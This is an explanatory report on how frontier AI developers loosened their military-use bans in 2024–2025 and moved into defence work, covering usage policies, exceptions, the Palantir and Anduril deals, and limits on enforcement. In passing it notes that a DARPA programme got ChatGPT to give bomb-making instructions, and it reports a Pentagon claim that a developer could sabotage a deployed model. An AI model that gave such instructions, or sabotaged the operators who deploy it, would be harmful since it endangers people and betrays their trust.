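# How frontier AI companies moved from military bans to national security work, 2024–2025

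## What the companies' military bans covered before 2024

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three leading AI developers loosened or removed their written limits on military use. In January 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses. Later that year, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began allowing exceptions for selected government agencies. In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed partnerships with defence contractors.

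OpenAI can fairly be said to have lifted a military ban. That description is misleading for Google and Anthropic, whose published rules had prohibited only certain kinds of work, above all weapons, and had left the rest open to military customers.

A customer ban excludes a kind of customer or a whole field, whatever the task, so an army could not use the model even to tidy up a procurement form. A use ban excludes a kind of task, such as developing weapons, whoever asks. Under a use ban alone, the army could use the model for the form, but the developer would have to refuse a private firm that wanted help with a missile.

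### Where a limit can sit

A company can put either kind of ban in its public principles, its general usage policy, or its contract with a single customer.

Principles describe what the company itself will and will not do. The company writes them and can change them without anyone else's agreement. No customer signs them, so enforcement depends on the company's managers and on whatever pressure staff, journalists and the public can put on them.

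A usage policy sets rules for customers. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that developers make them binding by writing them into terms of service or model licences. Some policies cover everything a company sells, while others cover a single model, as Meta's do for its Llama series. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) treats these model-specific policies as a separate type. Customers must accept the policy but have no say in revisions, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) lists at least five between November 2022 and October 2025. Developers enforce the policies themselves, by warning customers or cutting off their access, but Klyman reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they did so.

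A contract with one customer normally needs both parties' consent to change, and either party can in principle go to court over it. It can also depart from the general usage policy, for example through a contractual exception, which allows one customer to do what the policy forbids everyone else. Klyman warned that weapons makers might negotiate such exceptions in private while regulators and the public still assumed that the published policy reflected how people were using the model.

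A limit written into a contract can still be weak. Google's 2026 agreement with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) states that the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

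### Google: Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google set its limits in response to a staff revolt. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon develop AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme named Project Maven. In April The New York Times noted that the military could use the software to improve the targeting of drone strikes. By then, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later passed 4,000.

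The letter, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), opened with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". The signers asked Google to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the deal at a companywide meeting. Google described its Maven work as "non-offensive", and a spokesman said most employees who signed did so before the company had a chance to explain, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

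Some employees then resigned. Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, put the number at "about a dozen" in May. A few weeks later, Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens". The lower figure has the clearer origin. Google gave way and confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Associated Press' *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018) reported that Pichai published the AI principles days later, on 7 June.

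The document sets out seven objectives for Google's AI work and then four applications that Google "will not design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where the risk is material Google may still proceed if it believes the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
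- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies built for a purpose that conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law.

Every item on Google's list bans a use rather than a customer. In the next paragraph, Pichai wrote that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He added that Google would actively look for more such work.

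Staff had asked Google to rule out "warfare technology", which includes logistics, planning and intelligence software, but the principles covered only weapons and closely related technology. It is unclear whether they ruled out even Maven. Software that identifies objects in drone video is not itself a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps can separate the image from the strike. Google ended its part in Maven by letting a contract lapse. That decision was separate from the principles and left no rule against similar work later.

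On the day Google published its principles, Kelleher pointed out that nobody could tell which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose", or whose norms of surveillance counted. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", though he also promised a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". In practice, Google may have avoided more military work than the principles required. Nolan writes that the backlash made the company wary of any project to help the US defence industry. But management could drop that caution without changing the principles.

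The principles also governed Google's own conduct more than its customers'. Klyman's comparison from spring 2024 names six developers whose usage policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, and Google is not among them. The 2018 text allowed Google to have a defence ministry as a customer. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) cited Google's sale of AI services to the Israeli Ministry of Defense as a sign that such principles were mostly public relations. Whether the sale broke the principles depends on what the ministry did with the services, which is much harder for an outsider to find out.

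### OpenAI: a customer ban with little sign of enforcement

OpenAI's written policy went further. Until 10 January 2024, it forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* recorded the wording, and the appendix to the January 2024 research paper *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* reproduces it.

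OpenAI banned "weapons development", a specific use, and "military and warfare", a whole field. Since weapons had their own line, the natural reading is that "military and warfare" covered everything else armed forces do. The Intercept read it that way, as appearing to rule out any official use by the Pentagon. But both phrases were listed under a heading about physical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the ban didn't cover uses such as running an army's payroll.

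At a conference in March 2023, Phillip Chudoba of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and satellite analysis to the US military, spoke of using ChatGPT-like tools to help his analysts. The Intercept asked OpenAI that spring whether its policy allowed this and how it would enforce the ban. A spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further, which left the question unsettled. The policy left enforcement to OpenAI's discretion. The company "may" ask a violator to make changes, and serious or repeated violations "may" lead to suspension.

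Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, resells OpenAI's models. In June 2023, seven months before OpenAI changed its rules, Microsoft opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to customers of its government cloud. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the part of the Pentagon that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). In October, a Microsoft employee suggested at a Pentagon training seminar that the military use OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to create pictures for training battle management systems, the command software that helps officers direct troops, artillery and air strikes.

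When The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reported the pitch, Microsoft said that the Pentagon had not taken up the idea. It also said that a military customer buying OpenAI's tools through Microsoft would be subject to Microsoft's usage policies. If that is right, OpenAI's customer ban applied only to customers who bought directly from OpenAI. Klyman describes the same gap more generally, writing that developers seldom specify whether a cloud provider must enforce their rules and that the provider's own rules may be looser.

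OpenAI answered that it had no part in the pitch, had sold no tools to the Department of Defense and had no partnerships with defence agencies to use its models. So the company may well have kept to the ban in its direct sales. Smaller cases are less clear. In 2023, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA got ChatGPT to produce bomb-making instructions, and The Washington Times (2024) described confusion over whether OpenAI's projects with the Pentagon broke the company's guidelines. The Intercept reviewed the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site and found signs that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. None of these reports describes OpenAI cutting off a military user.

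*AIR-Bench 2024*, a test of how often models refuse risky requests, found that two newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 per cent of requests in the "military and warfare" category. The paper attributes this to the January 2024 policy change, but one of the two, version 1106 (OpenAI numbers them by month and day), came out in November 2023, when the ban was still in force. Either OpenAI relaxed the model before changing the policy, or the drop in refusals had some other cause. Refusals are also a poor way to enforce a ban on military customers. A company has to check who holds the account, because a model can recognise a request for a weapon design but ordinarily can't tell whether someone asking for a spreadsheet formula works for the military.

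### Meta and Anthropic at the end of 2023

Meta's terms for Llama 2, the model it offered for download in 2023, were the closest to OpenAI's. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited activities that present "a risk of death or bodily harm", including uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and to anything covered by US arms export rules. A separate line covered guns and illegal weapons, including weapon development. The policy combined a customer ban with a use ban, and it had the same ambiguity as OpenAI's because its list also fell under a heading about physical harm. It was broader than OpenAI's because it also named espionage and the nuclear industry.

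The policy was binding on users because Meta's licence incorporated it into the agreement. It was hard to enforce, since anyone who downloads a model can run it on private machines where the developer can't see how it is used. Klyman calls strict enforcement "near impossible" in that situation, but allows that a clear rule may still deter companies that prefer to stay within their licences. Meta kept the military clause through the period when the other companies changed their policies, and the clause remains in its 2025 terms for Llama 4.

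Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September of that year, barred customers from designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons, explosives and "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". It also barred instructions for violent acts. Businesses were further barred from gathering information about a person or group to track or target them, with "battlefield management applications" given as one example. That phrase would have covered much of what Microsoft was proposing to do with DALL-E, but because it appeared in a clause about surveillance, it could be read as covering only battlefield software for tracking people. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023) bound customers to these terms, and the company reserved the right to warn them, adjust the model's safety settings or suspend access.

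All of these bans apply to particular uses. Anthropic's September 2023 policy did not exclude armed forces, defence ministries or intelligence agencies as customers, though it came close to excluding the police. It forbade "any law enforcement application", with exceptions that let US police use Claude for office work such as summarising documents and for a few tasks such as locating missing persons. The military needed no such exception, so a navy could have used Claude to summarise its maintenance records, as long as it did not use the model for weapons, covert tracking or battle management.

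## How the written rules were changed

OpenAI deleted its limit on military use. Anthropic and Meta kept their general rules but exempted selected customers. Google replaced its list of banned applications with a general standard that it applies case by case.

How a company changed its rules determines how much outsiders can still check. Anyone could compare OpenAI's old page with the new one. An exception usually appears in a contract that only the parties have read. Google's standard is public, but outsiders rarely learn how the company applies it in a particular case.

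### OpenAI: deletion

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its whole usage policy and removed the words "military and warfare". The new text barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. This was slightly broader than the old text on weapons, which had listed only their development, but the ban on other military uses was gone. OpenAI's changelog entry for that day mentions clearer wording and more guidance for particular services, but not the military.

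OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". Felix declined to say whether that principle covered all military use. In a later statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), OpenAI said it was working with DARPA on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It said it was unclear whether the word "military" in its old policy allowed such work.

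The DARPA project is a fair example of the old rule's ambiguity, but one sentence permitting cybersecurity work would have resolved it. OpenAI instead lifted the restriction on every military task that did not involve weapons or harm. It also said it wanted "the ability to have these discussions" about national security uses in general, so clarity was only part of the purpose. Felix's refusal to answer showed that the new text was no clearer on the most important point.

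Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She told The Intercept that the rewrite put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. OpenAI did promise users flexibility under the new policy as long as they obeyed the law and harmed nobody, in wording quoted by The Independent. Khlaaf gave too little weight to the second condition, because OpenAI still banned weapons work that the law allows. She also expected the use of language models in war to add to civilian casualties, because the models make up facts and reproduce biases.

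Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and emerita professor at Lancaster University, said that replacing the ban on "military and warfare" with one on "weapons" could let OpenAI support the infrastructure of military operations as long as nobody used its technology to develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command and control systems around it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. She also noted that the change came when AI was already in use for targeting in Gaza.

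On 24 October 2024, the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) partly explained how it enforces its rules. It said its product policy and national security teams now formally review each proposed national security use against the usage policy and four values, which it calls democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. Its examples of work it might support included logistics, translation, and studying and reducing civilian harm.

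Those values are too broad to settle hard cases, such as whether a commitment to "protect people from harm" allows a weapon that protects some people by killing others. The reviewers also work for the company that wants the contract, and OpenAI did not promise to publish their decisions. The principles OpenAI issued in July 2026 go a little further by describing a growing body of "case law" built from past decisions, but OpenAI promises to share it only within the company.

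OpenAI has since restored something close to a ban on certain kinds of customer. The policy in force since 20 November 2026 forbids national security, intelligence and law enforcement use without OpenAI's "review and approval". It also lets the company exempt particular partners from its other bans. An army can no longer rely on the gap left by the 2024 deletion and has to apply for approval, but OpenAI can then permit more than the 2024 text did.

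### Anthropic and Meta: exceptions

Anthropic's policy had relied on exceptions from the start of its government business. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June of that year, lets the company sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. The contract's own limits and safeguards must be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

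Anthropic announced its first exceptions that month, as two Claude models went on sale in Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Selected agencies could now use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for purposes such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. Such work could easily have broken the general policy, which forbids tracking people's location or communications without their consent. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, the design or use of weapons, and "malicious cyber operations". It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier on its scale of how dangerous a model could be.

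Sixteen months later the company was preparing to go further. Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion*, a report from October 2025 that relies on one unnamed source, described four planned changes:

- Customers such as the Pentagon could carry out cyber operations with Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, as long as a human stayed in the loop. Until then they had used Claude only for tasks such as analysing cyber threats.
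- Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it.
- Customers could generate military content, such as war games and training materials.
- Agencies could try out possible future uses in a closed test environment, which Anthropic had previously restricted.

By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon users permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Neither side disputed this in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy had always included limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

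In June 2024, Anthropic set its promise beside a list of analytical tasks, so few readers would have thought it allowed attacks ordered by a lawful government. Anthropic could still argue that such attacks are not "malicious" and that the promise therefore holds. Axios's source mentioned a human in the loop, but the court's description of the January terms omits this, so it is unclear whether the contract requires one.

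Anthropic had little ability to enforce its limits on how the Pentagon used Claude. On the commercial version, its safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The court concluded that the limits were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. In negotiations that began in autumn 2025 over a new deployment, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

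During the same period, the public policy became more explicit about weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and keeps the 2024 clause on government contracts word for word. Someone who knew only the list of bans would badly misjudge what the Pentagon may do with Claude, as Klyman had warned. Anthropic announced its first exceptions, but the clearest public account of the later ones comes from a newspaper-style leak and a court case.

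Meta made its exception in November 2024, when Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which was adapting Llama for missions such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Meta's published terms still banned "military" and "warfare" uses, and Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, wrote that the decision appeared to contravene them. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV reported that Meta was making an exception to the policy, and that the exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A company can waive the terms of a licence it wrote, which answers the charge of a breach. But Clegg's announcement, unlike Anthropic's, did not list the bans that still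 applied to the exempted customers.

### Google: replacement

On 4 February 2025 Google withdrew its 2018 list of four AI applications it would not pursue. Google's *AI Principles* now set out three broad commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, none of which excludes any application. Google promises to develop and deploy AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". It also promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

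All of these elements were already in the 2018 text, in which Google promised to weigh benefits against risks, to keep its technology under "appropriate human direction and control", and to avoid any technology whose purpose contravened international law. But the 2018 text also ruled out weapons technology, such as a missile guidance system, however large its benefits. Supporters of such a system inside Google can now argue that its benefits are large enough. International law has a weaker role too. It is now one of several things, along with "user goals", that Google's oversight should take into account, whereas an unlawful purpose used to rule a technology out.

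Google explained the change in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards that companies could follow. They also cited competition between states. The growth of AI and the new standards are reasons to update a document from 2018, but they don't explain why a ban on building weapons had become unsuitable. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the ban. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the dropped pledge, a spokesperson referred it to a blog post that did not mention the pledge.

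According to the post, Google will decide partly by considering whether a project needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on general-purpose technology that is already widely available. Training a model to recognise one army's tanks would be bespoke work, while renting a defence ministry the same Gemini model that a bank uses would rely on general-purpose technology. Hassabis and Manyika did not explain how this difference would affect a decision, but the idea is probably that Google bears more responsibility for a tool it builds to a military customer's order than for one it sells to everybody.

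The distinction between general-purpose and specially built technology also dates from 2018, when Google listed the nature of its own involvement among the factors it would weigh. The distinction is less clear now because a general-purpose model can do some of the work for which Project Maven needed specially built software, given only a written instruction. If being general-purpose counts in a project's favour, more military work will be acceptable under the same principles each time the models improve.

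Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes a review in which executives study test results and risks before the company launches a model or an application. This review suits a new chatbot better than a defence contract, where the main questions are who the customer is and what it plans to do.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, called the new language vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), citing the aim of creating AI that "supports national security". That phrase comes from the blog post, not the principles, but the complaint applies equally to the principles, which never define "appropriate" oversight. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher quoted in Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025), called the change a dangerous precedent. The oversight clause was still in place on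 24 September 2026, when ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, saved a copy.

### Four cases under the old and new texts

Before OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, a defence ministry clerk who used ChatGPT to draft an order for boots was probably breaking the company's rules. The deletion made this allowed. Google and Anthropic never had a rule against using their models for procurement paperwork.

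OpenAI's January 2024 text seems to have allowed an order for missiles, because it banned developing and using weapons but not buying them. The November 2026 text explicitly bans weapons "procurement", and even an order for boots now needs OpenAI's approval if it counts as a national security purpose. Anthropic's current policy forbids buying conventional weapons only when the purchase is illegal, so OpenAI's public rules are now stricter than Anthropic's on this one task.

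A second case is an intelligence analyst who gives a model intercepted messages and satellite reports and asks whether a neighbouring country is about to attack. On its most natural reading, OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" excluded this use. The 2024 text had no such ban, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the policy prohibited "communications surveillance". It is unclear whether that includes reading messages that somebody else has intercepted. Under Google's 2018 principles, whether this use was allowed depended on whether the interception violated international norms, while its 2025 principles call for weighing the benefits and risks.

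Anthropic is the only one of the three companies to have addressed the case directly. Its June 2024 exceptions allow selected agencies to use Claude for advance warning of military activity, which Anthropic's announcement described as "opening a window for diplomacy". The announcement does not discuss the possibility that an agency could use the same warning to strike first.

The texts differ most on choosing targets for air strikes. OpenAI's old policy ruled this out. The 2024 version banned using weapons and injuring others. Most people would read that as covering the choice of a building to bomb, but it left unclear whether the ban applied to a model that only ranks targets, a gap Suchman had identified. In July 2026, OpenAI resolved this in the military's favour with principles stating that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", though they call for closer scrutiny. The principles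 also reject a fixed line between offence and defence. They require people to exercise "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not to approve every action the system takes. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles apply to its Pentagon work.

Google's 2018 principles would have barred a system built to select targets, as a technology that directly facilitates injury. It was unclear even then whether they barred an officer from asking a general-purpose model to select targets. The 2025 text bars neither use. International law adds little, since the laws of war permit strikes on military targets. The more specific limits are now in Google's contract with the Pentagon, which Fudan University, citing press reports, describes as allowing "any lawful government purpose". The contract's wording on autonomous weapons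 would not apply to a strike that an officer has properly reviewed.

Anthropic's general policy now bans targeting software, and in 2024 the company kept its ban on using weapons even for the agencies it exempted from other rules. The Pentagon's terms differ from the general policy. If an officer makes the final choice, the strike is not autonomous warfare, and neither of the two limits that Anthropic defended applies. AI Spectrum India reports that the company listed "operational planning" among the military's uses of Claude in February 2026. Whether planning includes choosing targets depends on contract language that the court did not reproduce.

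Designing a new nuclear warhead is weapons development. OpenAI's policy banned weapons development before and after January 2024 and still does, although OpenAI can now grant exceptions. Google's new principles no longer exclude it. Anthropic's current general policy prohibits nuclear "device design", and its 2024 exceptions kept the ban on designing weapons.

Much of the work on warheads, however, concerns weapons that already exist. A government physicist might ask a model to help predict how the plutonium in a thirty-year-old warhead will age. The result could help keep the warhead safe in storage, but it could also help a government confirm that the warhead will still explode. OpenAI's texts forbid weapons "development" without saying whether upkeep counts. Anthropic's general policy also covers modifying and testing weapons, but a government contract can override it. Under Google's 2018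 list, the answer depended on a technology's "principal purpose", which for a simulation of ageing metal could be either safety or destruction. Under its 2025 principles, Google's reviewers would have to weigh the benefits of a reliable nuclear arsenal against the risks, without guidance on how to do so.

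## The Palantir and Anduril deals and the idea of defensive use

Five months after Anthropic announced its first exceptions, it agreed to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data analysis company that works mainly for governments. Four weeks later, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of drones and air defence systems, to improve the US military's protection against drone attacks. Claude was to work on documents and intelligence data, while OpenAI's models were to help soldiers respond to attacks in progress, a use much closer to firing a weapon. OpenAI's leaders justified the project to their staff as defensive.

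### Claude on a classified network

Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced their deal on 7 November 2024. Anthropic supplied the Claude 3 and 3.5 models, Palantir supplied the software officials would use to work with them, and AWS supplied the cloud services. The Pentagon had accredited Palantir's system at Impact Level 6, which allows it to hold data classified as secret, one level below top secret. Few companies have that accreditation, so Palantir could probably get Claude onto secret networks much sooner than Anthropic could have alone.

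The partners said Claude would process large volumes of data, find patterns and help officials review and prepare documents. It would also help officials make better-informed decisions "in time-sensitive situations", while leaving the decisions to them. Helping with decisions is a broad task that could include summarising a long report or listing buildings to raid. By March 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude to write memos, analyse data and help generate battle plans, according to WIRED reporting carried in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Two unnamed people quoted in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) said US forces were using Anthropic's technology during the war with Iran.

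Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. But Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its top secret government cloud in May 2024, and in August it agreed with Palantir to offer OpenAI's models in classified environments alongside Palantir's targeting and data analysis tools. Fortune (2024) reported that agencies had not yet taken up that offer. Amodei's claim may therefore be true of actual use, or of models that a developer deployed itself, but OpenAI's models were offered first.

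Claude is only one part of Palantir's products. People at Palantir told the reporter Reed Albergotti that language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of a customised application, and are often there to make it easier to use. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) concluded that the military was still a long way from handing command to a chatbot. A small component can still matter a great deal, depending on what it does.

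### What Anthropic can see

When an official uses Claude through Palantir, Palantir's software passes the request to a copy of the model on a closed government network. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a federal court in a declaration that the company loses all access to Claude once a contractor runs it on an "air-gapped" system, one with no connection to outside networks, according to AI Chief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals*. Anthropic can't read the prompts or switch the model off, and it can update the model only if the government and the cloud provider agree.

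Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military operations. But S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer did not dispute that the company cannot alter Claude after deployment.

An unnamed source contradicted Ramasamy, telling Fox News that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified use. The source also said Anthropic was confident that all of it followed the company's policy. The source may have meant that Anthropic's partners kept it informed, in which case what Anthropic knew depended on what they chose to tell it.

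In January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Albergotti reports that Claude appeared on the screens of officials following the operation. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior administration official who said an Anthropic executive then asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only "strictly technical matters" with its partners. If the official is right, Anthropic had to ask its distributor how the military had used its model.

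A Defense Department official told Albergotti that the Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic also denies this account. Still, Anthropic could hardly count on Palantir to police Claude's use, because Palantir has its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect and, on principle, does not try to control how the government uses its technology.

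### How AI safety researchers received the deal

The Palantir deal divided people who work on AI safety, many of whom had supported Anthropic as the more cautious developer. An Anthropic researcher defended the deal online, arguing that the US government matters enormously to anyone worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and that trying to keep it from using the technology would not work. The researcher thought intelligence analysis seemed clearly acceptable, and that it was a mistake to demand that a safety-minded company also prevent every possible misuse by the state. A frequent critic of Anthropic largely agreed, saying that intelligence analysis and military technology have little effect on catastrophic risk, but worried that defence work would make the company harder to hold to account.

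Some replies raised risks well beyond document review. One commenter thought that training models for lethal work would make them more dangerous if developers couldn't fully control them. Another thought that autonomous weapons could make coups easier, but that better US security might offset the harm. Supporters of the deal expected the government to build its own models if companies refused to sell. An opponent answered that an intelligence agency would at least not sell its system to foreign governments.

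The critics' strongest arguments were about enforcement. They noticed that the announcement did not limit Claude to intelligence analysis. Another Anthropic employee checked internally and reported that the June 2024 terms still applied, including all their remaining bans. But Anthropic had presented foreign intelligence analysis as an example of an exception, so there could be others. Critics wanted the company to publish every exception and let a few of its employees inspect how agencies used the model.

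Later events supported both of their points. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and the company could not directly see how its models were used. The case for dealing with the government at all doesn't depend on either point, but it does require Anthropic to gain some influence through the relationship. A supplier has less influence when it can't see what its customer is doing.

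### OpenAI, Anduril and drones

Drones had become a serious threat to US and allied forces in the Middle East and Ukraine. Stone and Jain explained for Reuters that a counter-drone system has to notice an object in the air, work out whether it is dangerous and stop it, typically by intercepting it in flight. On 4 December 2024 Anduril announced that it and OpenAI would try to improve the military's ability to "detect, assess and respond to" such threats in real time. Anduril would contribute its defence systems, and OpenAI would contribute models to be trained on Anduril's library of data on drone threats and operations.

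The models were to combine urgent data quickly, reduce operators' workload and show them more clearly what was happening around them. An Anduril spokesperson quoted in Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024) said OpenAI's tools would be added to Lattice, Anduril's software for combining battlefield data, so that operators could assess drones "more quickly and accurately". The spokesperson's account leaves the operator in charge. The companies promised "robust oversight" but did not say whether a person would have to approve each shot.

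OpenAI and Anduril did not disclose whether any money was involved. Albon, who covers the US military, noted that the Pentagon had awarded Anduril a three-year, $100 million contract that same week to make Lattice's data network available to every military service. If OpenAI's models became a working part of Lattice, they could reach those services too.

OpenAI had agreed to more than Anthropic had in November. Anthropic had put an existing model into Palantir's software, while OpenAI's models would be trained on data from Anduril, a weapons maker, for a combat task. This would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare", so the project almost certainly depended on the company's removal of that ban in January 2024.

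OpenAI employees began questioning the deal on internal forums the day Anduril announced it. The Washington Post reviewed their messages, and The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises its findings. Staff doubted that the technology could be limited to defence against drone attacks and asked how OpenAI would prevent its use against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation. Some employees supported the partnership.

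Management replied that the work involved only defensive systems. Executives also argued that democratically elected governments need advanced technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the US also arms authoritarian allies.

The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable, because Anduril's announcement mentioned them. Anduril wrote that US and allied forces face aerial threats from "both emerging unmanned systems and legacy manned platforms". The next sentence gives counter-drone systems as the project's focus, but it describes their purpose as responding to "potentially lethal aerial threats", a phrase that also covers fighter jets. A system that identifies drones also has to recognise crewed aircraft, if only to avoid shooting them down by mistake. Preventing its use in attacks on those aircraft would require a rule about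 what operators may do with its output, and management's reply, as The Decoder reports it, contained no such rule.

### Three tests of "defensive"

Defensive use ordinarily means protecting people or equipment from an attack. Shooting down a drone that is carrying explosives towards a US base, as Anduril's system does, fits that meaning clearly enough, because the attack has already begun and nobody is on board to be killed. An interceptor is a weapon, so the project fits OpenAI's 2024 ban on using weapons to harm others most easily if destroying an uncrewed aircraft, unlike a crewed one, counts as harming nobody.

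It makes practical sense for a company that refuses to support autonomous weapons to allow an exception for missile defence, which often leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. In December 2025 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would let its models help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to call and check. Anthropic calls that "patently false" and says every version of the contract it proposed allowed missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

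The same counter-drone system could be mounted on a truck in an armoured column that is invading another country. If it shot down a drone sent by the defenders, it would save soldiers' lives, just as it does at the base, but it would also help the invasion continue. A defensive use of the system can therefore support an offensive campaign. In its announcement, Anduril promised to protect personnel and "ensure mission success" without distinguishing between kinds of mission.

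OpenAI couldn't prevent its model from being used in the invasion by training it differently, because the model's task would be the same either way. It would need a contract term limiting the operations in which the military may use the system, and a way to check whether the military complied. Anthropic's experience suggests that checking this is difficult on a closed network.

A strike on the drone's launch crew is harder still to call defensive. If the system tracks a drone back to the field it took off from and an officer orders an air strike on the people there, the strike may well prevent the next drone attack. But it kills people on the ground after their drone has left, which is an attack by the ordinary definition. The model may have contributed only the location, which it worked out while protecting the base. Calling the system defensive does not stop anyone from using that information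 to attack.

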